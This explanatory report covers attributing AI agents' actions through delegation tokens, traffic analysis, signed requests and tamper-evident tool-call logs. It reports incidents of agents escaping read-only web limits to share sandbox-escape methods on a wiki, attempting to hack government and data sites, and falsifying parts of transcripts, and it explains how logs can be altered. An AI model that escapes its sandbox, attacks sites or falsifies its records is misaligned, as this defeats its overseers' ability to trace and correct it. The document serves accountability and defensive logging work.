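Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping two maps of an agent's work, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where the information came from. Suppose the model made a refund under Owen's authority but copied the amount, £640, from a customer's email demanding it. Someone with only the first map would blame Owen, and someone with only the second might conclude that the customer had broken into the system.

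### Eighteen candidates behind one account

Suppose a wholesaler that supplies the shop has six agents and three staff members who use them. All six agents log in to its stock system through one service account. At 14:07 on a Thursday, that account deletes a price list. The argument that nobody can attribute the deletion from the stock system's log goes like this:

1. The stock system can record only what a caller presents to it and what the connection reveals.
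2. All six agents present the same credential, and they send nothing else that tells them apart.
3. Each of the three staff members can start any of the six agents, and the credential stays the same whoever does.
4. The log entry therefore fits every combination of agent and person, which makes 6 × 3 = 18 candidate pairs.

If each agent also sends its own identifier, the log shows which agent made the deletion, leaving 3 possible agent-user pairs. If the harness also records the logged-in user, 1 pair remains. Recording the user but not the agent would leave 6 pairs.

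The third premise is the easiest to dispute, since staff often have favourite agents. If only one person ever uses the pricing agent, an agent identifier is enough to settle both questions. The count of 18 can also be too low. It assumes that a person started every run. If the agents also run on a schedule, "nobody" becomes a fourth possibility and the total rises to 24. It also assumes that nobody outside the wholesaler has the credential. If the credential were stolen, the list of candidates would be open-ended, and a correct-looking agent identifier that the thief could type in would prove little. The identifier has to come from something the agent can't share, such as its own key, or from a harness that the agent can't alter.

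#### Timing and network addresses

One could object that the wholesaler doesn't need any of this, because it knows the deletion happened at 14:07 and can ask which agents were running and who was at their desk.

Sometimes this works, as it might for the three programs that share the shop's payment key, but usually several agents are running. If each agent is busy half the time, independently of the others, the chance that the other five were all idle at 14:07 is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. On average, two and a half of them would also have been busy, which leaves about ten or eleven of the 18 pairs. Real offices are probably worse, because everyone tends to be busy at the same hours. Knowing who was at their desk helps less than it would with ordinary software, since an agent can keep working for hours after the person who started it has gone home. The wholesaler also needs a reliable record of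 when each agent ran, which is part of the log that this objection was supposed to make unnecessary.

Network addresses help identify an agent when each agent runs on its own machine. Six agents on one server will normally share an address, and a cloud company may give the same address to another customer next week. An address also identifies a machine, so it doesn't show which of the three people made the request. Timing and addresses are worth keeping because they can confirm or contradict other evidence, but a deployer that relies on them alone may be unable to trace an action.

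### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

A bearer token works for whoever holds it, so when the support agent sends email through Marta's login, the mail server identifies the sender only as Marta. If the agent had a separate account, the server would identify the agent but might not identify the person it was working for.

The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to record both the user and the agent. The agent sends one token for the user and one for itself to the service that issues tokens. The service checks both and, if the agent may act for the user, issues a new token with the user as its subject and the agent in a separate "actor" field. A system that receives the new token can apply Owen's permissions and still record that an agent made the call.

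The standard also allows impersonation, in which the token has no actor field. Whoever receives such a token can't tell the agent from the user, so a deployer that issues one through token exchange still has the problem Marta started with. The token can be narrower in scope and shorter-lived than her login, which is useful, but it doesn't help attribute actions to the agent.

#### A chain of two agents

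Suppose the shop later splits its support agent in two. The support agent talks to the staff, and a separate refund agent deals with the payment company. Owen asks for a refund, and the tokens change as the request moves along:

| Step | User | Current agent | Earlier agent | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen logs in | Owen | None | None | All support tasks |
| The support agent exchanges his token | Owen | Support agent | None | Refunds |
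| The refund agent exchanges that token | Owen | Refund agent | Support agent | Refunds |
| The refund agent calls the payment company with the shop's old key | None | None | None | Everything the key allows |

The permissions should shrink or stay the same at each exchange. This works for the first three steps but fails at the fourth, because the payment company accepts only its own keys and the refund agent has to use the shared key instead of its token. The payment company can then tell only that the request came from someone at the shop. The shop can fix this on its own side if the refund agent's harness stores the token's details next to the payment company's reference number. Otherwise, the first three steps don't help trace the refund.

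The chain can also break between the agents. The support agent might send the refund agent the message "refund order 4417" with no token attached, and the refund agent might act on its own standing permission. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one agent hands a task to a second, which picks an outside add-on that retrieves sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the second chose the add-on at runtime.

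Even when the chain is unbroken, the standard requires a system that receives the token to base its decision on the user and the current agent, and to treat earlier agents as information only. A rule such as "no refunds that started with the web team's test agent" therefore needs another mechanism. Surapani and colleagues add that delegation can branch and merge. If the refund agent combines requests from Owen and a colleague into one bulk payment, a token with a single user can't properly describe that payment.

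The token also shows whose authority the agent used, but not what that person asked it to do. If a customer had used an email to trick the support agent into paying £640, the token would still carry Owen's name and would look like fairly strong evidence against him. To clear him, the shop would also need his stored request.

### What outsiders can work out from traffic

Most websites never receive such a token. Their owners see a network address, a time and whatever the visitor decided to send. In 2026, several groups of researchers tried to identify agents from this kind of evidence. In two cases, the company that ran the agents later confirmed the identification, which provides a check on how well the methods worked.

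#### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, agents left about 18,000 posts on DseWiki and related sites. DseWiki is a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous ten years. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the agents were working on timed tasks that required looking things up online. They were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they found a way to make ordinary read requests change the wiki's pages. They then used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

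The researchers, Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues, concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI. The agents said so, but that is weak evidence because anyone can claim to be from OpenAI. The agents' network addresses didn't settle it either, because many requests came through Tor, which hides where its users are, or from AWS and DigitalOcean, which rent machines to the public.

The wiki publishes its visitors' network addresses, and on June 21 addresses related to OpenAI appeared among them for the first time. The agents, which had been active on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped the next day, apart from some edits on July 1 and 2. On June 26, the wiki had visits from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. Von Arx and colleagues inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the wiki and shut the agents down. It seems far-fetched, though possible in theory, that a hoaxer watched the visitor list and stopped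 at the right moment.

*OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, published on September 4, acknowledges that its evidence was limited to what the agents had written on the wiki, while OpenAI had the agents' reasoning. It describes the link to OpenAI, which proved correct, as one of several educated guesses. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards. Reuters had earlier reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and OpenAI didn't immediately answer questions about what it knew or why it had waited.

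The confirmation showed the wiki's owner that OpenAI had run the agents, but not which runs had written which posts or who at OpenAI had started those runs. On September 16, the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing unexpected model behaviour, along with six reports. Because the scheme is voluntary, the organisation that ran the agents still decides how much outsiders learn about which agent acted and who started it.

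#### Following the same agents elsewhere

Once the posts were public, other people could search for similar ones. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his own AI agent, had it look for the odd names and repeated phrases, and was sharing new sites within hours. Investigators also matched identical strings of data, timestamps and obscure research questions, such as one about cancer in Iowa. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* reports that one investigator found 18 more sites and that Von Arx's group had credible evidence for 23. Some of the activity came from addresses at Microsoft Azure, which OpenAI and many other companies use.

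These methods link one set of traces to another. They identify an owner only if the owner of one set is already known. Each further link makes the identification less certain, as work by Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, shows.

urlquery.net is a free service that opens a web address in its own browser so that people can check suspicious links. An agent can use it to reach a page indirectly, and the target website then sees the service's address instead of the agent's. But urlquery.net keeps public records of its scans. Transluce examined these records, and *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents tried to hack three providers of public data: Data USA, the University of New Mexico's digital library and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

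The investigators linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to the agents from the wiki, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. Use of one technique, in which agents packed a small program into a web address, collapsed on urlquery.net the same day that activity on the wiki did. The investigators didn't make the same direct link for the attempt in New Mexico. They saw no sign that any of the three attempts had succeeded, but couldn't rule it out because users can run private scans that leave no public record.

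*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, by Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), appeared a week later. On June 17, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, and over 10,000 of these carried a tag that began with "oai". Nearly all the tagged requests fitted one question in a public test of web research released by Google. This suggests what the agents were doing but doesn't establish who ran them, because anyone can run a public test or add a tag. Cable and colleagues found similar tactics in 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, 13 of which carried attack code, but declined to attribute them to OpenAI with confidence. OpenAI said it was looking into the reports, according to TechRadar's *AI agents aggressively tried to hack US and Canadian government websites*.

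By mid-October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* listed five cases, two of them marked "Model and operator unknown". One concerned searches of historical newspapers, and the other an attempt to answer a test question about a recording by the pianist Erroll Garner. In another case, the investigators identified the models as versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok. Knowing the models doesn't identify who was running them, because developers sell access to their models or release them for anyone to download.

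#### Asking the agent who it is

The same difference between a model and its operator complicated an investigation in October. Swarmchasers, a group of researchers, noticed agents trying to get visitor data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents sent their results to temporary inboxes, and 15 of the 16 inboxes the researchers could read had been created from Tencent Cloud. By itself, this was weak evidence of Tencent's involvement, because Tencent rents that cloud to other companies.

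Requests from the agents' code also carried the name of a forwarding server, "hysandbox-ats". Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* explains that the "hy" suggested Tencent's Hunyuan models, although whoever runs such a server can call it anything. One of these requests reached an inbox a second after the inbox was created and 35 seconds before its address appeared anywhere public. Only the system that created the inbox could have known the address by then, so the forwarding server and the agents were part of the same operation.

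The researchers then questioned the agents by hiding text in their own online report, which the agents seemed to be reading. The text invited the agents to write to an inbox and state their model, task and operator. NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* reports that several replied that they were Claude, Anthropic's model.

An agent that calls itself Claude may be running on another model. Researchers asked other models who they were, without giving them any instructions about identity, and Tencent's Hy3 answered "Claude" in 29 of 36 tests, according to Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026). DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. When the researchers asked in Chinese, neither model gave that answer in any of 12 attempts. A model can pick up the answer from training on another model's text, or the harness may instruct it to call itself Claude.

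The group also compared coding style by decoding 426 of the agents' programs and asking 12 models to write similar ones. None of the 426 used capital letters in the line that declares a web page's format, but the Claude models did in 79% to 97% of theirs. About two thirds of the agents' programs fitted on a single line, compared with 3% to 10% of Claude's. These differences make it unlikely that the agents were running on Claude, but the researchers said the comparison didn't settle which model was running.

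Two days after the report, Tencent confirmed that it had run the agents. According to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, the company said it had been evaluating other companies' models and that the activity didn't come from Hunyuan. So the cloud addresses and the server name had led to the right organisation, but the early guess about the model was wrong, and the agents' own answers were probably wrong too. An agent's statement about its identity is worth recording as a lead but should never count as an identification.

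### Marks hidden in the text

Coding style is an accidental clue, but a deployer can also plant clues deliberately. In implicit execution tracing, the software that generates each agent's text slightly shifts its choice of words, following a pattern that depends on a secret key. Readers don't notice the shift, but somebody with the keys can test a finished document for each pattern and estimate which agent wrote which passage, even if the logs are gone and nobody has labelled the text.

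In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues found that information about responsibility can be partly recovered when ordinary logs are missing. This could help with a report that several agents write together and an employee then pastes into an email. The recovery is only partial, which matters if somebody could lose their job, or a supplier its contract, because of the result.

The method also needs a fair amount of text, because it relies on a statistical pattern in word choice. The refund call contained an order number and an amount, so there was hardly any wording to carry a mark. The deployer has to set up the keys before anything goes wrong, and outsiders without them can't run the test. At best, the test identifies an agent but not the person it acted for. The method is a sensible backup for written work, but it can't replace a log of tool calls.

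### Signed requests and agent identifiers

Websites would have less to guess at if agents identified themselves in a way that others couldn't fake. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard also known as RFC 9421, supplies the technical part:

1. The organisation that runs the agent creates a pair of keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other.
2. For each web request, its software uses the private key to sign chosen parts, such as the website's name, the page and the time.
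3. The website uses the public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed a signed part, or signed it with a different key, the check fails.

Unlike a bearer token, the private key stays with its owner, so a website that receives a signed request can't use the request to pose as the agent elsewhere. The standard doesn't specify how a website finds out whose key it is, so the parties need a trusted directory or some other arrangement.

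If Anthropic's agents normally signed their requests, signatures would have exposed a false claim to be Claude fairly quickly. They would have helped the wiki less, because agents that look for ways around their restrictions may also find a route that doesn't sign requests, such as Tor or urlquery.net. The organisation should add signatures at a gateway that all the agents' traffic has to pass through, and block the other exits. A website can't treat every unsigned request as suspicious, because people's browsers don't sign theirs. And if a thousand agents sign with one key, the website can identify the organisation but not the agent run, which is the wholesaler's problem again.

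In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Chan, Kolt and colleagues propose giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The parties dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up related information. An investigator could find out whom to contact, and a business could check whether the system had a safety certificate. They think identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people. Customers could drive adoption as much as governments, since a bank might refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier.

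The main objection to identifying agents is privacy. If a person's agent shows the same identifier everywhere, websites can combine their records and learn that the same person asked about a cancer drug and looked for a new job. If an agent has only one user, its identifier effectively identifies that person. Websites could also use the identifier to block people or charge them more.

A new identifier for every run avoids most of this. The deployer keeps a private list of which run belonged to whom and consults it when somebody makes a justified complaint. The website receives only the organisation's name and a reference number, which is generally all it needs. This hides little when the "organisation" is one person at home, who would need a larger company to sign on their behalf. It also requires the deployer to keep the list, protect it and answer complaints honestly. The wiki's owner could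 have sent OpenAI a reference number in June and asked it to stop the run, but would still have relied on OpenAI for everything else.

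## How to record tool calls so that the record can be trusted

An agent identifier or delegation token helps an investigator only if somebody stores it with the call. The harness is the natural place to store them, but it is also the part of the system closest to the agent, so a fault or intruder that affects the agent may also affect the harness's log. A deployer can record the same call in three other places, each with different gaps.

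### Four places to record a call

| Place | What a record made there contains | What it leaves out | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The request, the proposed call, any approval and the result | Calls by other programs with the same key, and work inside the tool | The harness's administrator, and the agent if it can write to the harness's files |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Calls and replies for every agent and tool that uses the gateway | The conversation, and tools the agent reaches another way | The gateway's administrator |
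| Tool or MCP server | Calls from every caller, and what the tool did with them | Calls that something blocked earlier, and the agent's other tools | Whoever runs the server |
| Operating system or cloud account | Files, programs, connections and cloud operations, however the agent caused them | Who asked and why, and effects in other companies' systems | The administrator of the machine or account, and an agent with the same rights |

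A harness log can miss a call that gets around the logging code. *ElephantBroker* (2026), a proposed system for running agents, therefore checks calls in the harness and also puts a proxy between the agent and the model. A tool call that bypasses the harness check still appears in the model's output, where the proxy can catch it.

A gateway is a program that relays an agent's calls to its tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that calls to MCP servers over the web must now carry the request type and tool name in their headers, so a gateway can log which tool an agent called without opening the message. The arguments are still inside the message, so a gateway that reads only the headers would record that the agent made a refund but not that it was for £640. Shell commands and calls to local MCP servers usually bypass the gateway.

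The tool's own record can show what happened after a call arrived. AI Engineer's *Tracing MCP Agents Across the Client–Server Boundary* describes how developers who can trace their own code end to end can no longer observe the work once an agent calls a remote MCP server. If the refund server had to contact the payment company twice before the refund succeeded, the harness would record one call, but the server could record both attempts.

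The operating system is the best place to catch the separate effects of a script like "cleanup". *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for supercomputers that uses operating-system probes, much as AgentSight does, and sends the evidence to a central verifier, which keeps a tamper-evident log. The system is about 4,300 lines of code, so a research computing centre could plausibly run something like it, but a kitchen equipment shop probably couldn't. On rented machines, the cloud provider's log records some of the same effects. AWS recommends using CloudTrail, its log of calls to AWS services, alongside an agent's own records.

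Who could alter a record matters most when the agent can run commands or edit files. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A deployer should treat any log the agent can write to as the agent's own account of events, and keep another record that the agent can't reach.

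### Why two records are better than one

Keeping two records is useful mainly because a mismatch between them can reveal a problem. If the harness log has 12 refunds for Monday but the payment company lists 14 made with the support agent's key, either the harness failed to log two refunds or somebody used the key outside the harness. If the harness log shows a successful refund that the payment company never received, Marta should check whether the harness stored the model's description of the result.

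This works only if the two records don't fail for the same reason. Two logs that the same harness writes to the same disk will probably disappear together. For the support agent, the harness log and the payment company's list are a good pair, and the second costs nothing. For a coding agent that uses a shell, a record from the operating system or cloud account is more useful than a gateway. A company with many agents will probably also want a gateway so it can log all their calls in one format.

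Somebody also has to match the entries. Marta could match 14 refunds by time and amount, but nobody could do that reliably with thousands of calls to a records server. A shared run identifier solves this:

1. When Owen's message arrives, the harness creates a random identifier for the run.
2. The harness attaches it to every tool call. MCP messages have a field for such extra information, called "_meta", and Model Context Protocol documents standard names for identifiers placed there.
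3. The server reads the identifier and stores it with its own entry.
4. An investigator searches both logs for it and gets the whole run.

According to Langfuse, which makes tracing software, the client and the server produce separate traces without the second and third steps. The protocol's maintainers standardised the field names because logs would not match if developers used different names for the same field.

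The payment company won't recognize this format, so the harness has to store the company's reference number with the run identifier instead. The server should use the run identifier only for matching, since any program that has received it can copy it. The identifier should never contain a customer's name, because several other companies may receive it.

### What OpenTelemetry and MCP provide

Deployers can log tool calls with OpenTelemetry, an existing open standard that Claude Cowork uses to send events. It describes each operation as a "span" with a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Its conventions for AI standardize field names so that one company's software can read another's records.

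OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives tool calls their own type of span. The only field it requires in every such span is the type of operation. It recommends including the tool's name, and the call's identifier if one is available. The arguments and result are "Opt-In", with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. A product can therefore follow the conventions and record only that some tool ran. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds the agent's name, identifier and version, and the conversation's identifier, where they are available. The tool-call span has no field for the person, the credential or an approval, so the shop would have to add these itself.

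The conventions allow sampling, in which the software keeps only some of the spans. Sampling saves money and does little harm when a developer is looking for slow steps, but it would be a serious fault in a per-action log, because the shop would have no record of most of its refunds. The deployer should switch sampling off for tool calls.

The conventions are also unfinished. On August 21, 2026, their separate repository still had the status "Development" and no official release, according to TrueFoundry. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) compared 13 software packages that produce these records. Some used their own field names, and one attached tool calls to a larger operation instead of giving each its own span. A dashboard that expects different names shows zeros with no error message, so a search for Monday's refunds could come back empty even though the data exists. Groves,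 an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, advises developers to check the raw output rather than rely on claims of compatibility, which seems right and takes perhaps an hour.

MCP's Logging feature lets a server send the client diagnostic messages, such as "connection failed", but it was never a per-action log. Under the current rules in Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), the server may send these messages only if the client asks for them in its request. They must not contain secrets or information that identifies a person, and the client may discard them.

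The July 2026 revision deprecated this feature, which will keep working for at least twelve months. According to Model Context Protocol, it added complexity for little value and overlapped with better tools. Developers should now use OpenTelemetry or, for a program that runs locally, its ordinary error output. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a page for Python developers, says, "Nothing in-protocol replaces it." A deployer who adopts MCP therefore gets a standard way to call tools and link records, but still has to build or buy the log.

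### Setting up the support agent's log

Suppose that after the wrong refund, the shop asks its web team to set up a proper log. Each of the four support staff now has a separate login, and the software company's harness lets customers run their own code before and after every tool call. Setting up the log takes eight steps.

1. The web team gives the agent its own access. It gets a new key from the payment company that allows only refunds, and stores it in a gateway. The harness receives a token for the gateway that expires after 15 minutes, so a token that leaks into a chat is useless by the next morning. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed authorization system that runs on a separate machine, likewise keeps keys and rules away from the agent. The agent also gets its own mailbox, and Marta logs it out of hers.

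2. The harness writes one entry before each call and another after it, with the fields of a per-action log. Both have the same call number, much as Microsoft pairs the start and end of each tool call in its Azure SRE Agent. The number also helps with repeated calls. If the connection to an MCP server breaks before the reply arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier, according to Model Context Protocol. The refund server could then log two requests for one kettle. If the harness keeps its own call number for the repeat, Marta can tell it from a second refund.

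3. The harness records refusals and approvals as well as completed calls. An approval entry should include how long the person took, since somebody who approves thirty refunds in a minute probably isn't reading them. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed system for enforcing signed permissions on agents, plans to measure this delay and how often people abandon a confirmation.

4. The harness removes secrets before it sends an entry anywhere. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, include API tokens that leak through logs among typical deployment failures. The web team can test the redaction by putting a made-up card number in a message and then searching the stored log for it. Li and colleagues also warn that text from an attacker can distort a log. The harness should therefore keep customers' words in a separate field, and any model that later helps to search the log should treat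 them as data and not as instructions.

5. The entries go to storage that the agent can't change. The harness's account there can add entries but can't edit or delete them. For records that matter for compliance, AWS recommends a storage setting called Object Lock, which prevents changes until a set date. The person who runs the agent shouldn't also control the log, which in a small shop may mean asking the accountant to hold the password. Microsoft keeps a separate record of administrative changes to the SRE Agent and to the place that holds its logs, so an administrator who deleted that place would leave a trace elsewhere.

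6. The web team sets retention periods before it locks anything, because it may be unable to shorten them later. The short entries go into locked storage. The text of requests and emails, which contains most of the personal data, goes into a separate store with a shorter period, and each entry holds a reference to it. OpenTelemetry recommends this split for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes.

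7. The web team sets alerts for gaps. Marta gets a message if a call has a first entry but no second after five minutes, if a number is missing from the sequence, or if the payment company lists a refund that the log doesn't contain. A log that has stopped working can look just like a quiet evening, so the harness also makes a harmless test call every hour, and Marta hears about it if no entry appears.

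8. Every few months, the shop rehearses. Somebody picks a refund from the payment company's list, because a refund picked from the log could never reveal a missing entry. A colleague then has half an hour to find out who asked for it, what the model proposed, who approved it and which customer records the agent read in the same run. AWS suggests saving common searches in advance so that nobody has to write them during an incident.

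The first step will probably take the longest because it depends on what the payment company offers. If the company can't issue a key that allows only refunds, giving the support agent its own key is still much better than having three programs share one.

### Detecting changes to the log

Nian and colleagues rate log protection on a four-level scale. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At the second, append-only storage prevents anyone from deleting or reordering old entries. The third level links the entries in a hash chain, and the fourth adds digital signatures. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed made changes to the record detectable.

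In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash calculated from its own content and from the previous entry's hash. In aiAuthZ, the calculation also includes the entry's sequence number:

hash of entry *n* = SHA-256(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, but its results are far too long to work out by hand, so a toy version is used here to show how the chain behaves. It starts with the code 500. To get the code for each entry, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the entry's number and the refund in pounds, and keep the last three digits.

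| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £25 | 7 × 500 + 1 + 25 = 3,526 | 526 |
| 2 | £640 | 7 × 526 + 2 + 640 = 4,324 | 324 |
| 3 | £18 | 7 × 324 + 3 + 18 = 2,289 | 289 |

Suppose somebody wants to hide the wrong refund and changes the second entry to £64. Its code should now be 748, because 7 × 526 + 2 + 64 = 3,748, but the log still contains 324, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice. If they also replace 324 with 748, the second entry looks right, but the third entry's code should then be 257 and the log contains 289.

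The intruder can get past this by also replacing 289 with 257. Every code then matches, and nothing in the log shows that it ever contained £640. Deleting the third entry is even easier, because the first two still match each other and nothing in them shows there was a third.

Marta can detect both tricks if she has written down "entry 3, code 289" somewhere the intruder can't reach. The recalculated chain ends in 257, and the shortened one has no third entry. She needs only the latest number and code, so she could email them to the accountant every evening. Entries logged since the last email remain unprotected, which is a reason to send the number and code hourly if software can do it. aiAuthZ makes the latest hash available for this purpose and suggests keeping it in locked storage or a public append-only log.

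In the toy version, a refund of £1,640 would also give the second entry the code 324, so somebody could add £1,000 to the refund without breaking the chain. SHA-256 doesn't have this weakness, because nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

A test of a real system had the same result as the toy example. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a design for agents that work across organisations, reports that the design's check caught forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments. The check didn't catch entries deleted from the end of the chain, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

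If the log service signs each entry with a private key, an intruder without the key can't rebuild the hash chain with valid signatures. The payment company or a customer's lawyer can check the signatures without relying on the shop's software. But the remaining signatures are still valid after somebody deletes the last entry, as the *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* test shows. The shop could also rewrite its own log and sign it again, since it owns the key. The latest hash is therefore much better evidence in a dispute with a customer if somebody other than the shop has held it since Monday.

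The four-level scale can mislead a deployer who just aims for the top level. A signed log in an ordinary file ranks above plain append-only storage, but only append-only storage would have prevented the deletion. The shop should sign its log, store it in append-only storage, and keep the signing key where the agent can't use it.

None of these methods ensures that an entry is accurate. If the harness sent £640 but recorded £64, the chain would preserve the mistake, and only a second record would reveal it.

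Removing an old entry breaks the chain, so a deployer needs a way to delete personal data without removing entries. aiAuthZ calculates the chain from decisions and hashes of the content, and stores the content itself separately in encrypted form. It can then erase the encrypted content after the retention period and leave the chain intact. A deployer who copies this design should mix a random value into each piece of content before hashing it, and erase that value along with the content. Otherwise, somebody could still guess a short item, such as a postcode, from its hash.

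### What checking and recording cost

The delay figures that Nian and colleagues report come from a program called Aegis, which is unrelated to the supercomputer system of the same name in *Attestation is All You Need*. Aegis extracts the text from a call's arguments, scans it for signs of danger and applies the deployer's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. It works with 14 agent frameworks and keeps a signed hash chain.

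Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set covering seven categories, including data theft and unauthorized tool use. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), and its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

The delay is the most convincing of these results, because other systems have similar or shorter delays. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports about 2.7 milliseconds per action for a similar check and record, including 0.8 milliseconds to seal the record. In *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a signature took about 0.1 milliseconds and an update to the hash chain less than 0.015. *AuditWeave* (2026) recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core. That was 93 times slower than adding them to an unprotected list in memory, but still far faster than any agent makes calls. These are all developers' measurements of their own prototypes, mostly without heavy traffic.

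The attack result is much weaker evidence. A program that misses 6% of attacks would have about a one in twenty chance of catching all 48, even if the 48 were a random sample of real attacks. Somebody selected them, so they weren't a random sample, and real attackers can change their approach when a call fails.

The false alarms may matter more in daily use. If the support agent makes 200 calls a day, a rate of 1.2% would flag two or three harmless ones. Marta might put up with that, though she turned off the confirmation prompts within a week. At that rate, a company with a million calls a day would have 12,000 false alarms daily. The measured rate is based on six calls, so the true rate could easily be half or double that.

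The test also didn't measure whether the log was complete. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the log records the agent that made a call more reliably than the chain of people and agents behind it. Aegis is good evidence that checking and recording every call is practical for a deployer, but it provides little evidence of how many attacks the checks would stop.

### If the logger fails

If a harness can't record a tool call, it must either make the call without a record or stop. *strands.tools.mcp.mcp_instrumentation*, a documentation page for AWS's agent-building toolkit Strands Agents, supports the first option: "Telemetry must never fail the tool call itself." If the toolkit can't attach the trace identifier to a call, it logs the error and proceeds with the call. This is sensible for tracing data, which mostly helps developers find faults.

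*Mandato* will treat any gap in its log of tool calls as a defect. It plans to test for gaps by deliberately restarting its proxy and interrupting its decision service, then comparing the calls that reached the tools with the log entries. The target is a 100% match. Any deployer could run a similar test by switching the logger off for ten minutes and seeing what the agent does.

The main argument for stopping the agent when logging fails is that investigators are most likely to ask about calls made during the failure. The fault that broke the logger may also have affected the agent, and an intruder who knows that the agent continues without a log has a good reason to disable the log first. But if the agent stops, the same intruder can easily shut down the support desk by disabling the log. Stopping can also do harm, for example if a hospital's agent is passing on urgent test results.

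Stopping tool calls while the logger is down would delay few of the shop's calls. If the logger is down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes a month, and the shop's 200 daily calls are spread evenly over the day, roughly six calls a month would have to wait. A deployer whose logger fails much more often should repair it before arguing about whether calls should stop.

The decision can also depend on the call. The support agent can look up the shop's opening hours without a log, because nobody will need to reconstruct that. Refunds, emails and reads of customer records should wait until logging works again. An agent whose work can't wait could write entries to a small local store during the failure and send them on afterwards, as long as somebody is alerted immediately and the agent stops when the store is full. Those entries deserve less trust, because the agent might have been able to change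 them while they were stored locally.

Stopping on failure protects the record only if the harness waits for the storage to confirm the first entry before it makes the call. *Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit log in the background through a temporary buffer, which is faster, but a crash could lose entries for calls that have already taken effect. If the harness fails to record a refund's result in the second entry, it can't undo the refund, so it should hold the agent's next refund or email until a person has checked with the payment company. Meanwhile, Marta can pay urgent refunds by hand through the payment company's dashboard, which keeps its own record.

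## What laws and official guidance require

Probably no law requires the kitchen equipment shop to keep the log its web team set up. Laws against default passwords cover physical devices. The EU's logging rules cover a list of sensitive uses and start in December 2027, and the American incident-reporting laws apply only to the largest AI developers. Official guidance goes much further, but it is voluntary.

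### Default passwords

The UK and California both regulate the kind of factory password that Mirai exploited. Under the UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, whose security rules took effect in April 2024, passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or another network must be unique to each device or set by the user. California's SB 327, in force since 2020, requires makers of connected devices to build in reasonable security. A device that people can log in to from outside the local network meets that standard if it has a unique preset password or makes the user create a new credential before first use. SB 327 doesn't explicitly ban shared default passwords, but a maker that shipped every device with the same one would have trouble defending it.

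Most agents fall outside both laws because they are software. SB 327 defines a connected device as a physical object and excludes unaffiliated software that the user chooses to add. The British rules also apply to products, and they exempt ordinary desktop and laptop computers. ServiceNow gave every customer the same secret, which these laws try to prevent in cameras, but a hosted platform isn't a device. Mage AI's software, which users installed themselves, wasn't a device either, and it had no password to regulate. A smart speaker with a built-in agent would be covered, but only for its passwords. Agents mostly use keys and tokens, and the British rules exclude API keys.

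From December 11, 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require products with digital elements to have a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorized access. These products include software that a company sells for customers to install. They must also record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, though the user can opt out. The law generally does not cover purely hosted agents or open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

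### Which agents the EU's logging rules cover

The EU AI Act has the most direct logging duty, but only for "high-risk" systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services, but only the specific uses named in each area count, such as screening job applicants. Answering order queries and paying refunds are not listed.

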